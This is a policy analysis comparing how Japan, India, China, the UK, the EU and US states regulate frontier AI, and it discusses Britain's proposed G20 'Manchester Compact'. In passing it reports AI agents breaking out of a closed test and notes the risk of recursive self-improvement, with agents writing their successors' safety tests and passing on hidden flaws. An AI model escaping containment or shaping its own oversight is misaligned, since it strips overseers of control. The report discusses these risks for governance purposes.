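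Japan endorsed the Seoul ministers' plan for risk thresholds, but the AI law it later passed contains none. The government responds that the new law works alongside existing ones. Using a model to break into a hospital's computers, for example, is already a crime in Japan. But criminal law deals mainly with the attacker and does not require developers to check before release whether their models would help with such an attack.

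Japan has put more effort into international rules. It led the G7's Hiroshima AI Process, and its safety institute belongs to the network of government testers. The 2025 law lists a leading role in international cooperation among its basic principles. This work gives Japanese officials access to expertise and other governments' methods, but no power over a company that refuses to cooperate.

### India: guidelines instead of a statute

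India's ministry of electronics and information technology published the India AI Governance Guidelines in November 2025, three months before the New Delhi summit. The committee that wrote them, led by Balaraman Ravindran, a computer scientist at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, advised against a separate AI law for now.

The committee had two main reasons. Existing laws on information technology, data protection, consumer rights and crime cover many of the harms AI can cause, so the government could fill particular gaps by amending them. The committee also worried that early regulation would hold back a technology India needs for its development. One of its seven principles is "innovation over restraint", meaning that responsible innovation should come before caution, other things being equal.

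India's guidelines list severe risks such as loss of control and threats to national security, along with malicious use and discrimination. The committee proposed a national database of AI incidents, a classification of risks based on evidence from India, and a larger role for the country's AI Safety Institute, which the government announced in January 2025. It also wanted a governance group of officials to coordinate ministries and regulators.

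But the guidelines do not require frontier developers to test their models, set risk thresholds or report accidents. The incident database would depend on reports from companies and public bodies, and companies have a reason not to report embarrassing failures. The committee says India can write new laws later if the evidence shows they are needed, and its long-term plan allows for this. This approach is reasonable for harms that start small, such as faulty loan decisions, because officials can learn from early cases, but it is riskier for a pandemic or a large cyberattack, because the first case might already be a disaster.

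India has been quicker to regulate harms that voters can see. Since February 2026, binding rules have required online platforms to label AI-generated images, audio and video, and to remove unlawful material within three hours of an official order. The government was therefore willing to impose strict duties on foreign technology companies, but chose not to do so for catastrophic risk.

### China: strict rules for public services

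China endorsed the Bletchley Declaration, did not endorse either Seoul text, and then endorsed the Paris statement and the New Delhi Declaration. Of the three texts it endorsed, only the Bletchley Declaration mentions catastrophic harm.

In China, the main binding text is the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which took effect on 15 August 2023, before the first summit. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, issued them with six other agencies. They apply to companies that offer AI-generated text, images, audio or video to the public in mainland China. If a service could influence public opinion or mobilise people, its provider must carry out a security assessment and register its algorithm with the regulator. In practice, officials often test a chatbot before they let the company launch it. This gives the Chinese state a say before a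 service is released, which Britain, Japan and India all lack.

The tests concentrate on what the model writes. Under a technical document from February 2024, which later became the basis of a national standard, companies must prepare at least 2,000 test questions. At least 90% of a sample of the model's answers must be acceptable, and the model must refuse at least 95% of a set of questions it should not answer. The document lists 31 risks. The first group is political offences, such as inciting people to overthrow the state, and the other groups include discrimination, commercial wrongdoing and violations of people's rights.

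The document also told companies to pay attention to models that might deceive people, copy themselves or help someone make biological or chemical weapons, but it set no pass mark for any of these. A company could therefore pass the numerical tests with a model that never criticises the Communist Party but gives useful advice on growing a pathogen.

The measures also exempt companies and research institutes that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public. If a Chinese developer's AI agents broke out of a closed test, as OpenAI's did in July 2026, the developer might have broken cybersecurity law, but the measures would not have required it to make the test safe. The government included the exemption deliberately. Its first draft, in April 2023, was stricter. In the final text, it promised equal weight for development and security and encouraged innovation. British and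 Japanese ministers describe their own, much looser systems in similar terms.

Since September 2025 China has also required labels on AI-generated material. An amendment to its Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, commits the state in general terms to stronger monitoring of AI risks, but sets no specific requirements for developers.

### Loss of control as guidance

The clearest official Chinese text on catastrophic risk is the second version of the AI Safety Governance Framework, published in September 2025 by a national standards committee under the internet regulator's guidance. It adds preventing loss of control to its principles. It warns that AI might spread knowledge of nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons, and that future systems might escape human control. But the framework is guidance, and it sets no capability level at which a company must stop.

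In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek, Huawei, Tencent and Zhipu, signed safety commitments organised by the AI Industry Alliance of China, an industry body with close links to the government. They promised to set up safety teams, test their models for dangerous behaviour, protect their data and infrastructure, be more open, and research frontier risks.

These promises resemble the first part of the Seoul commitments, but they contain no risk thresholds and no promise to withhold a model. DeepSeek and Alibaba, which had stayed out of the Seoul commitments, did join this time. In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, and the consultancy Concordia AI published a framework that does propose thresholds for biological, cyber and loss-of-control risks. Companies are not obliged to adopt them.

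China does address AI safety, contrary to a common claim. But its government can fairly be criticised for using its strongest powers to control what the public reads, while relying on advice for dangers that could kill large numbers of people. Chinese officials would reply that their framework names those dangers and that standards can become compulsory later. The labelling rules partly support this reply, because they include a mandatory technical standard. Still, a Chinese developer that found a serious biological risk in an unreleased model would have no specific AI safety rule on what to do next, unlike a developer in Europe or California.

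### China's proposal for a world AI body

In July 2025, at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, Chinese Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, and his government suggested Shanghai as its headquarters. The government published a Global AI Governance Action Plan the same day. South Korea's national AI plan, *대한민국 인공지능행동계획* (국가인공지능전략위원회, 2026), summarised the Chinese plan's aim as leading global technical standards and multilateral cooperation.

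The plan supports the United Nations' work on AI and promises to help developing countries with infrastructure, training and data. It also calls on countries to test AI systems for risks and share information about threats. The plan is not binding and proposes no limits on AI models' capabilities.

The US government had published its own plan three days earlier, aiming to export American AI to its allies, so governments in Asia and Africa received two competing offers within a week. China's offer appeals to countries that want cheap access to the technology and a say in decisions about it. It would also give the Chinese government, which is outside the network of government testing institutes, a forum where it sets the agenda. Two rival forums could still exchange information about accidents, but governments would find it much harder to agree on a common limit on dangerous models if the United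 States and China each preferred a forum the other had not joined.

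## The Manchester Compact: a new attempt at international limits

On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a committee of MPs that governments urgently needed to agree on the principle that people must always keep control of AI systems. The Manchester Compact is his proposed international agreement on that principle. He wants to build it through the G20, a group of major economies that includes the United States, China, India and the EU. Britain is due to take over the G20 presidency from the United States later in December and will host the leaders' summit in Manchester in November 2027.

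Burnham had quickly come to take the subject seriously. He admitted that he at first needed persuading to give AI its own cabinet minister, according to a Politico report relayed by the Greek news site Enikos in *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026). At the United Nations in September, he offered Britain as an "honest broker" for a global agreement (Stanciuc, 2026, *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*). He also faced questions in the Commons after Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, put the chance that AI would pose a species-ending risk within ten years at more than 10%. In reply, he acknowledged "risks to national security", as quoted in AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*. By the end of November, he was speaking of a "dangerous tipping point".

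### AI systems that build their successors

The tipping point Burnham had in mind is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop better AI systems with little or no human direction. Developers already use models to write code, run experiments and analyse results, which shortens the time needed to produce the next model. If that model can do more of the work, the one after it may arrive sooner still, and people may gradually lose track of what is changing and why.

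Burnham asked the AI Security Institute to publish the letter in which it had briefed him on this danger, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026). The institute's directors wrote the letter, which is dated 29 November. The government released it the next day, on the afternoon Burnham spoke to MPs.

The German blog ai-monitor, in *#waskannschonpassieren* (2026), summarises the figures in the letter. OpenAI told the institute that each of its researchers directs almost six eight-hour days of work by AI agents per working day, up from half a day at the start of the year. Anthropic reported that AI now leads 26% of its research and development while people only supervise, up from less than 1% in February. METR estimated from companies' internal data that models are improving about twice as fast as a result.

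The first two figures measure how much work companies give to AI, not how much useful research they get from it. OpenAI's agents still need human help with, or fail at, just over half of their multi-hour research tasks. METR's estimate is more informative because it concerns the speed of progress itself, though it too depends on what the companies chose to share.

Doubling the speed of research would halve the time governments have to respond, but it would not by itself lead to runaway progress. That would require each generation of models to speed up the next. Suppose one generation takes 12 months to develop and each later one takes half as long as the one before. The first five would take about 23 months, and all the later ones together less than another month. Real development would probably run into limits before then, because training takes time and chips, and each further improvement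 may be harder to find. The letter's figures cannot show whether the speed-up or these limits will be stronger.

The institute was more definite about control. De Zoete and Burnikell told Burnham that there are "no known methods" for ensuring that a model "consistently acts as its developers intend" (Faisal, 2026, *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight*). They saw "no reliable evidence" that today's techniques could keep more capable systems safe. They also said that current safety methods have "significant limitations" (The Straits Times, 2026, *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*).

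Automated research makes this problem harder. According to ai-monitor, about 30,000 agents work at once on Anthropic's internal platform, far more than its staff could watch. An agent with a hidden flaw might write the training code or safety tests for its successor, and so pass the flaw on.

### The four guardrails

*We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) sets out four guardrails that Burnham wants governments to agree on: human control, openness about risks, independent checks, and public benefit without misuse.

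**Human control** means that AI does what people want, and that people can tell when it is going wrong and step in. Governments at Bletchley had already named control problems as a risk, and ministers in Seoul had named the evasion of human oversight. Burnham has made human control a condition that AI systems should meet. But if the institute is right, no developer can yet guarantee that a model will do what people want.

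The second part is more practical, because governments could require developers to monitor their agents and keep the means to shut them down. These safeguards can still fail, as the attack on Hugging Face showed. Burnham's guardrail also leaves open what should happen if nobody can show that a model is under control. The companies in Seoul at least promised to withhold any model whose risks they could not keep within their own limits.

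**Openness** means that developers tell governments and the public what they know about the risks, and report incidents quickly. The first part of this repeats the Seoul promise to publish safety frameworks, which several signatories have not kept.

Quick incident reporting adds to the Seoul commitments, which do not require it. It is probably the easiest of the four guardrails to agree on, since EU and California law already requires it of the leading developers. A G20 agreement could extend the practice to countries without such a rule, including Britain. It could also set a common definition of an incident and a common reporting deadline, so that a company would not have to file different reports on the same incident with different governments.

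**Independent checks** let outside experts establish whether developers are managing the risks. This guardrail mostly repeats Rishi Sunak's aim at Bletchley. Governments and companies have only partly achieved that aim, as Anthropic's refusals in September showed. The Seoul commitments were weaker because they let each company decide what role outsiders would play.

Burnham's version is broader than Sunak's in that experts would examine how a company manages its risks as well as what its finished model can do. This matters for self-improving AI, because the danger could arise inside a laboratory before the company has anything to release. But so far Burnham has only asked companies to be transparent and offered them the institute's help, and his business secretary opposes making outside testing a legal duty.

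He also offered the institute's expertise to other countries. Most governments have nobody who can test a frontier model, so this could be useful to them. But they would be relying on access to the models, which Britain itself cannot guarantee.

**Public benefit without misuse** means that people can be confident that AI is a force for good, developed for science and medicine and kept away from "bad actors". It combines Bletchley's concern with misuse and the interest in benefits that dominated Paris and New Delhi. It is too vague for anyone to check whether companies comply. Ministers in Seoul were more precise, naming chemical and biological weapons.

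None of the four guardrails includes a risk threshold, and Burnham's public list does not include the Seoul ministers' plan for one. Thresholds could return through the technical standards the institute is drafting.

### Standards first, a political agreement later

According to the Politico report, Britain plans to first seek consensus on technical standards for developing advanced AI, based on the four guardrails, and then try to conclude the political agreement. The institute is to publish details of the standards before G20 leaders meet in Miami in December.

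Starting with standards makes sense because governments can agree on how to test a model before they agree on how much danger to accept. They also need common methods, as the institutes' first joint test showed. But a testing standard does not determine what a government should do when a model fails. Governments would decide that in the second stage, where their interests differ most.

Politico compares Burnham's plan with Gordon Brown's response to the 2008 financial crisis. Brown, the last British prime minister to chair the G20, hosted its leaders in London in April 2009. They set up the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulation. Its decisions are not legally binding, but governments have put many of the standards it promotes into law. AI standards could become binding in the same way.

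Circumstances were much more favourable in 2009. The financial crisis had already cost the largest economies a great deal of money, their governments wanted to act, and most had banking regulators who could apply new rules. Leaders met less than seven months after the bank Lehman Brothers collapsed, whereas the Manchester summit will take place sixteen months after the attack on Hugging Face. Few G20 members have a regulator for frontier AI.

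Burnham himself has called November 2027 too late. Anthropic's figures support that view, since the share of its research led by AI rose from almost nothing to about a quarter between February and November 2026. If development continues at a similar pace, the leaders in Manchester could be setting rules for a way of working that the companies had adopted long before. An earlier agreement on incident reporting alone might be more useful than a complete compact in November 2027.

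Waiting also delays legislation in Britain, because the government wants an international agreement before it introduces a dedicated AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). If the talks fail, Britain will have neither the agreement nor the law. In the meantime, British negotiators will ask other governments to accept independent checks that Britain does not require at home.

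### Washington and Beijing

The United States used its G20 presidency to argue for the opposite approach. On 1 September, a White House official said that Washington would press members not to create new bodies to oversee AI, as Stan (2026) reported in *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything*. The next day, the G20's innovation ministers issued a statement that stressed national sovereignty. The Trump administration wanted other countries to follow its lead on AI policy, but its own officials disagreed about strategy, according to Curi (2026) in *Trump's AI team fractures over strategy against G20 backdrop*.

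Governments can share common standards and keep their sovereignty, because each could adopt the standards through its own laws and have its own institute apply them. But sovereignty gives a government a reason to refuse foreign inspectors, or any international body with a say over its companies. Washington would therefore be most likely to accept a compact that created no new organisation. Yet the main product of Brown's summit was a new organisation, and China has proposed an AI organisation with its headquarters in Shanghai.

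The G20 works by consensus, so American or Chinese opposition could strip the compact of substance or block it. *'Rise to this moment'* (Stan, 2026), a report on Burnham's speech at the UN, describes his proposal as a push for global rules that Trump rejects. *How the UK should push for safer AI* (Krasodomski, 2026) argues that Britain can lead on preventing loss of control over AI but needs the support of both the United States and China.

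Britain's claim to be an honest broker rests on its wide range of contacts. At the UN, Burnham called Britain America's closest ally and mentioned its ties with the EU and its work with China, India and Brazil, according to Teknisk Ukeblad's *Burnham*. He also announced in the speech a partnership with the United States on AI and defence. That may make the US government more willing to listen to Britain, but it gives Chinese officials reason to doubt Britain's neutrality.

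American and Chinese officials also met directly in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI risk. That November, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people, rather than AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Burnham's principle of human control is similar but would apply much more broadly. A government can promise to keep AI out of nuclear launch decisions without slowing its companies, but limits on self-improving AI would affect research on which both countries are competing.

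Both governments have a reason to want such limits, because a country whose developer lost control of a model would probably be among the first to suffer. Each also has a reason to hold back, because it might restrain its own companies while the other country carried on in secret. Outsiders can examine a product on sale but can hardly see how a company uses a model in its own laboratory. Any limit on automated research would need a way for each side to check on the other without revealing commercial or military secrets, and the guardrails do not include one. The research Britain has promised on verifying companies' claims could matter more to an agreement than the wording of its principles.

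Britain could instead start with the governments that are ready to agree. Enikos's headline uses the phrase "coalition of the willing". These governments could share incident reports, use the same tests and set similar conditions for selling models in their markets. Companies would find it harder to ignore a large group of customers than a single country. But conditions of sale would not cover developers' internal research, where self-improvement would begin.

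### The other forums

Burnham's proposal joins several other attempts to reach international agreement on AI. None of them can stop a developer from building or releasing a model.

| Forum or text | Date | What it can decide |
|---|---|---|
| UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance | First held in Geneva, July 2026 | Governments can compare policies and look for common ground, but cannot bind one another |
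| UN scientific panel on AI | Preliminary report, July 2026 | Scientists can assess evidence, but do not set rules |
| Norwegian-Finnish initiative | Launched September 2026 | Supporting governments can coordinate their demands for international control of AI |
| Dumfries House Principles | 4 December 2026 | Developers can follow them voluntarily |
| Geneva AI Summit | 21–22 June 2027 | Governments can endorse a declaration, and companies can make new commitments |

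The UN has the widest membership. The General Assembly created both the dialogue and the panel in August 2025, so countries outside the G20 have a say there. This makes the UN a good place to discuss who benefits from AI and who bears the risk, but a slow place to negotiate detailed limits on a handful of companies.

Norway and Finland launched their initiative the day before Burnham's speech at the UN. More than 20 countries joined, including Germany, Canada and Ireland, according to Teknisk Ukeblad. The initiative's supporters could form the core of a coalition if the G20 cannot agree, but they could also divide their efforts between two similar projects.

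The Dumfries House Principles appeared four days after Burnham's appeal. They were drafted with AI developers and were not intended as regulation. Companies may more readily accept principles they helped write, but the Seoul commitments had the same advantage. As with those commitments, the new principles' effect will depend on whether companies make specific promises and let someone else check them.

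Governments will have a chance to act at the Geneva summit, five months before Manchester. As its chosen theme suggests, the Swiss government wants to connect innovation with trust. That leaves room for work on severe risks, though they would not be the main subject. Switzerland is not a member of the G20, so it does not have to build its summit around what that group can agree. Governments could use the meeting to adopt common rules for reporting incidents, or to return to risk thresholds. Companies are also due to publish the statistics on AI use that they promised in New Delhi. Governments could ask them to report at the same time how much of their research is now done by AI, using a common measure so the answers are comparable.

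## Why some governments legislated and others did not

California has a binding law on frontier AI. It endorsed none of the summit texts, because American states do not take part in the summits. Japan endorsed every text but has no binding rule on frontier AI. The table shows where ten governments stood in early December 2026. The fifth column leaves out the general powers of courts.

| Government | Summit texts endorsed | Binding frontier rule | Who assesses the risk | Who can stop a model | In force |
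|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | Bletchley, both Seoul texts, Paris, New Delhi | Yes | The developer; officials can reject its assessment | The European Commission | August 2025, enforceable since August 2026 |
| California | None | Yes | The developer | Only the developer | January 2026 |
| New York | None | Yes | The developer | Only the developer | January 2027 |
| Illinois | None | Yes | The developer, with a yearly outside audit | Only the developer | Frameworks and audits from January 2028 |
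| South Korea | Bletchley, both Seoul texts, Paris, New Delhi | Partial; no model is known to be covered | The developer, which reports to the science ministry | The science ministry, if a developer breaks the law | January 2026, with most fines suspended |
| United States (federal) | Bletchley, both Seoul texts, New Delhi | No | The developer, with voluntary government tests | Federal officials, through national security powers | None |
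| United Kingdom | Bletchley, both Seoul texts, New Delhi | No | The developer, with voluntary government tests | Only the developer | None |
| Japan | Bletchley, both Seoul texts, Paris, New Delhi | No; its AI law has no penalties | The developer | Only the developer | None |
| India | Bletchley, the Seoul ministers' statement, Paris, New Delhi | No | The developer | Only the developer | None |
| China | Bletchley, Paris, New Delhi | Partial; strict rules for public services | The developer; officials often test public services | The internet regulator, before a public launch | August 2023 |

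Illinois is the latest of these governments to legislate. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Crowell & Moring. Most of the law follows California's, but from 2028 large developers must also hire independent auditors every year to examine their models' risks and safeguards.

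The US federal government has restricted access to AI models without having a frontier AI law. CSIS describes an export control directive of 12 June that blocked anyone who was not a US citizen from accessing Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models.

### One model under five systems

Suppose a company with $200 million in yearly revenue trains a general-purpose model with 4.5 × 10²⁵ operations, then offers it to the public worldwide as a chatbot.

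| System | Do the frontier duties apply? | What the company must do |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | Yes, because the model is above 10²⁵ operations | Notify the Commission, test the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and secure the model, as well as meet the basic duties on documentation and copyright |
| California | No, because the model is below 10²⁶ operations | Nothing under SB 53 |
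| New York | No, for the same reason | Nothing under the RAISE Act, even after it takes effect |
| South Korea | No, for the same reason | Tell users that the service is AI and label what it generates |
| United Kingdom | No such duties exist | Nothing specific to frontier AI, though the testing institute may ask for access |

The company's modest revenue does not exempt it in the EU. The percentage limit on fines, 3% of turnover, would be only $6 million, so the fixed limit of €15 million would apply instead.

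Eichen's *A window into South Korea's AI Basic Act* explains that a foreign company without an office in South Korea must appoint a local representative if its AI services earn more than 10 billion won (about $7 million), among other possible triggers.

More training could bring the model under American law, because *California SB 53 September 2025 (Artificial intelligence models* (AGORA, 2025) counts later fine-tuning towards the threshold. If the company uses another 6 × 10²⁵ operations to improve the model, the total reaches 1.05 × 10²⁶. The company must then publish a short report on each new model, tell the state about critical safety incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. It still needs no safety framework, because its revenue is below $500 million.

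New York would impose similar duties, but the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) sets penalties for failing to publish or report only for large developers. This company could therefore ignore those duties without risking a fine under the act.

If a group with $400 million in revenue buys the company, the company becomes a "large" developer, because both states add up the revenue of affiliated companies. It must then write, publish and follow a full framework, although the sale does not change how dangerous its model is.

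In South Korea, the extra training would satisfy only the first of the law's three conditions. If the model also met the other two, the company would have three months to document its safety measures for the ministry, and 24 hours to report a serious incident.

Our original model is typical of the known models at this scale. According to CSIS, the research group Epoch AI was tracking around fifteen models between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ operations in May 2026, and three above 10²⁶. These estimates suggest that most such models fell under the EU's strictest rules but outside the American and South Korean ones. That gap should narrow as more models pass 10²⁶. Crowell & Moring cite projections of about 30 models above that level by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

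### Bills already under way, and elections

The EU had a head start. The Commission had proposed the AI Act more than two years before Bletchley, so legislators only had to add general-purpose models to a bill they were already negotiating. California passed SB 53 without a head start. A legislator introduced the bill in January 2025, after the governor had vetoed its stricter predecessor, and it became law in under nine months.

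Governments can base their AI laws on those of other governments. South Korea's legislators wrote theirs after the "ChatGPT shock" and were partly inspired by the EU, according to Yoo (2026), in *Why South Korea's AI Basic Act looks unfinished on day one*. New York amended its law within months to bring it into line with California's, which IAPP's *The new frontier* calls a rapid example of the "Sacramento Effect". Dunne (2026), in *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation*, thinks California, New York and Illinois coordinated their laws intentionally. Copying explains well how laws spread among the states, but it doesn't explain why British ministers, who could have copied the same texts, did not.

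A change of government clearly mattered in the United States, where Donald Trump revoked Joe Biden's AI reporting order on his first day back in office. In Britain, the party that won the election had promised a law on frontier AI, but more than two years later there is still no bill.

### Where developers are based, and the fear of losing them

Jonathan Reynolds, the British business secretary, argued that Britain has hardly anyone to regulate. But the EU, which has the strictest rules in the table, also has few frontier developers, and none of the leading American developers is based in Illinois.

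Hosting AI developers could make a government more or less likely to legislate, because the government has more power over them but also more to lose if they leave. California used its power to legislate, but Congress, which has authority over the same companies, did not. A developer's location therefore affects how easily a government can enforce rules but doesn't reliably predict whether it will adopt them.

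Fear of losing investment or access to models is a better-supported explanation. It helped delay the British bill. Companies warned EU legislators of similar losses, and the legislators postponed the rules for high-risk systems but kept those for frontier models.

South Korea also compromised by suspending most of its fines. In both places, economic worries weakened or delayed parts of the law but did not prevent it. Britain's smaller market and its reliance on American companies for early access to models may have made it more cautious about legislating.

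### Competition between the United States and China

Trump and Reynolds have both cited this rivalry as a reason for caution, which fits the idea that governments avoid rules because their competitors might not follow.

Competition over AI is a more convincing explanation for why the American state laws are mild than for why some governments did not legislate. California, home to most of the leading American developers, legislated during that competition. China requires security assessments for many public AI services, and its companies have remained competitive.

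### What research on lobbying has found

Most research on AI lobbying covers how companies try to influence policy more than how often they succeed. For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 experts about how industry could gain too much control over regulation. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting (influencing which issues governments take up), thirteen mentioned advocacy, and ten mentioned influence over academic research. The experts worried about weak or skewed rules as well as having no rules at all. Their answers identify plausible channels of influence but can't show that lobbying defeated a particular bill.

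A peer-reviewed study from 2026 classifies the industry's methods in more detail. AI Accountability Lab's *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* presents the study as a way to recognise how companies control the public narrative and affect regulation. The University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how 'Big AI' influences AI laws and oversight* adds examples, including political donations, officials who own shares in the companies they regulate, and policymakers who later work for AI companies. Matt Clifford's move from advising the British prime minister to lobbying for Anthropic fits the last example, but it came well after ministers had postponed their bill.

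*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence against the simple explanation that industry controls regulation. Anyone can send written comments to an American agency when it plans a rule or asks for information. Some researchers suspect that companies use these comments to overwhelm officials with technical material that only the companies can produce.

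Tran and colleagues found little support for the idea that public comments alone give companies control of the information officials receive. They gathered 13,698 comments on 40 federal AI proposals and requests for information. After removing very short comments and mass campaigns, they used language models to extract and classify the sources cited in the remaining 2,664. For comments of the same length, businesses supplied less evidence than other groups did. Universities, governments and civil society groups cited significantly more research and law.

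That finding covers only one channel of influence. Companies can also influence officials through private meetings, donations and job offers, and citation counts do not show whose advice an agency followed. Tran and colleagues studied federal agencies, but legislatures wrote the frontier laws in the table.

The history of individual bills is more direct evidence. CSIS found that California legislators added a requirement for outside evaluation to SB 53 in July 2025 and removed it before the final vote. The first version of New York's bill had a similar requirement, which legislators dropped after fierce opposition. They also dropped the bill's whistleblower protections.

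The Illinois bill is evidence against the lobbying explanation. Legislators kept its compulsory audits, the state's House passed it unanimously, and OpenAI endorsed it. On the day of the House vote, OpenAI also published a framework designed to fit the three states' laws. But a company may support a law because it has already prepared to comply, and OpenAI wants Congress to turn the state rules into a single national standard.

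When Pritzker signed the bill, he blamed Congress's inaction on many federal politicians being "captive to special interests", according to *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (Dougherty, 2026). That is a political accusation, and members of Congress would be divided even without lobbyists, because they also disagree about state powers.

Lobbying better explains what the laws contain than why they passed. Companies fought hardest against shutdown requirements and compulsory outside checks, and California and New York passed laws without either. The New Republic's *Risk Assessment* describes SB 53, the milder bill that became law, as the end of a "years-long lobbying battle". Some supporters consider this outcome sensible. The American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, argues in *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) that compulsory transparency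 is the right place to start because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can.

### Vague texts, uncertain risks and public incidents

Britain endorsed the declarations of three of the four summits and passed no frontier AI law. This broke no promise, because the texts were vague. But the EU endorsed the same texts and did legislate, so vague wording cannot by itself explain why Britain did not. More precise wording might not have helped either. The Seoul ministers' statement was the most specific of the government texts, but its plan for risk thresholds did not lead to an agreed threshold.

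Another explanation is that governments find it easy to postpone action on a danger they describe as distant and uncertain. Rishi Sunak argued that Britain should understand AI before legislating, and India's advisers wanted evidence of harm first. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) warns that industries have often used such arguments to delay regulation, by funding biased research and insisting that the evidence was still too thin. That history is a reason to ask who benefits from waiting, though requests for evidence can be sincere.

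California's legislators were just as uncertain about the risks. They wrote in SB 53 only that advanced systems "could have capabilities that pose catastrophic risks". They concluded that the state needed reports from developers to find out, and New York's legislators reasoned the same way. Uncertainty is a good reason to pass a law that collects information, but a much weaker reason to pass a ban.

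Public incidents have put legislation on the agenda. The AI Kill Switch Act and the British government's cybersecurity amendment both followed the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026. But every frontier law in the table had passed its legislature by then, and neither Congress nor the British Parliament had completed a new one by early December.

Alarm over Mythos, which Anthropic announced in April, also led the White House to consider requiring the most capable models to go through a government process before release. Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, spoke of releasing them only after they had been "proven safe", according to CSIS. The order Trump signed in June made the process voluntary.

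Most of these explanations, taken alone, fail in at least one important case. Together they suggest that a frontier law is easiest to pass when legislators have a text to build on and require little more of companies than the leading ones already do. The EU is the main exception to the second condition, because its law gave officials power over companies' decisions. Its bill was also well under way before AI politics turned against regulation.

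### Would the laws exist without the summits?

The EU would almost certainly have regulated frontier models without the summits, since it had started before Bletchley. The summits may have had more influence on the code of practice that followed. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (2026) argues that the code's drafters built on commitments from the summits. *Towards Frontier Safety Policies Plus* (2025) points out that both the draft code and the Seoul commitments asked for the core elements of a company safety framework.

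The EU code resembles the Seoul text, but both may have drawn on the same source. According to *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), the Seoul text drew on frameworks that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already adopted. The drafters of the EU code could have borrowed from those frameworks directly.

In the findings at the start of SB 53, California's legislators traced their ideas to a report commissioned by Governor Gavin Newsom and to safety frameworks, which they said the major developers had established voluntarily. They also complained that not all developers were reporting enough. New York's findings on voluntary frameworks are almost identical, and neither state's findings mention a summit.

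The Seoul summit may still have helped indirectly. Nine of the twelve companies with frameworks published them after the summit, so legislators had more examples to cite as evidence of an industry practice. But the three earlier frameworks came from leading developers, and would probably have been enough to make that case.

The 10²⁶ threshold in the state laws comes from Biden's executive order, which CSIS considers the first internationally influential document on governing frontier AI. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes summits as a "hook" for governments to announce their own plans. The Bletchley summit may therefore help explain the order's timing, but it is unlikely to explain its threshold.

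CSIS attributes the similarities between the rules to "coevolution", in which the same experts, companies and campaign groups worked on several texts at once. Yoshua Bengio, who helped lead the drafting of the EU code, also supported California's first bill and is listed as a reviewer of the draft of *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025). People like Bengio got a place to meet and a common vocabulary from the summits, but they would have found other ways to work together.

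The order of events also suggests that the summits did not drive legislation. *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine* (2025) describes the Paris summit of February 2025 as the point at which the agenda moved decisively from safety to innovation. California, New York and Illinois all passed their laws after that summit, and the EU published its code, when legislators following the summits should have been losing interest in frontier risk.

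South Korea is the hardest case to judge. Its National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act seven months after the country hosted a summit. Hosting may have made the subject a higher political priority, but the aftermath of ChatGPT's release and the EU's example are better documented causes.

These laws would probably exist without the summits, though some of their wording might differ. The summits more plausibly led to the government testing institutes, their international network and the Safety Report. Governments might eventually have created similar bodies anyway, but the summits gave them a deadline for having something to announce.

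Published safety frameworks are mixed evidence of the summits' influence. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* calls the summits a "key generative process" for voluntary commitments, and *The Future of the AI Summit Series* argues that they strengthened the position of safety teams inside companies. The nine later frameworks fit this account, but none of the Chinese signatories had published a framework by late 2025, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). The Seoul deadline seems to have influenced mainly companies that already faced pressure from Western governments, researchers and competitors.

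In Britain, a summit may even have made legislation less likely by strengthening the voluntary arrangement for early access, which officials now fear losing. The voluntary system also leaves a gap in accountability that only a law could fill. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) credits the leading developers with investing more in safety than any law required, but rates the accountability of their voluntary commitments as "failing" because developers do not have to justify their decisions in any forum.
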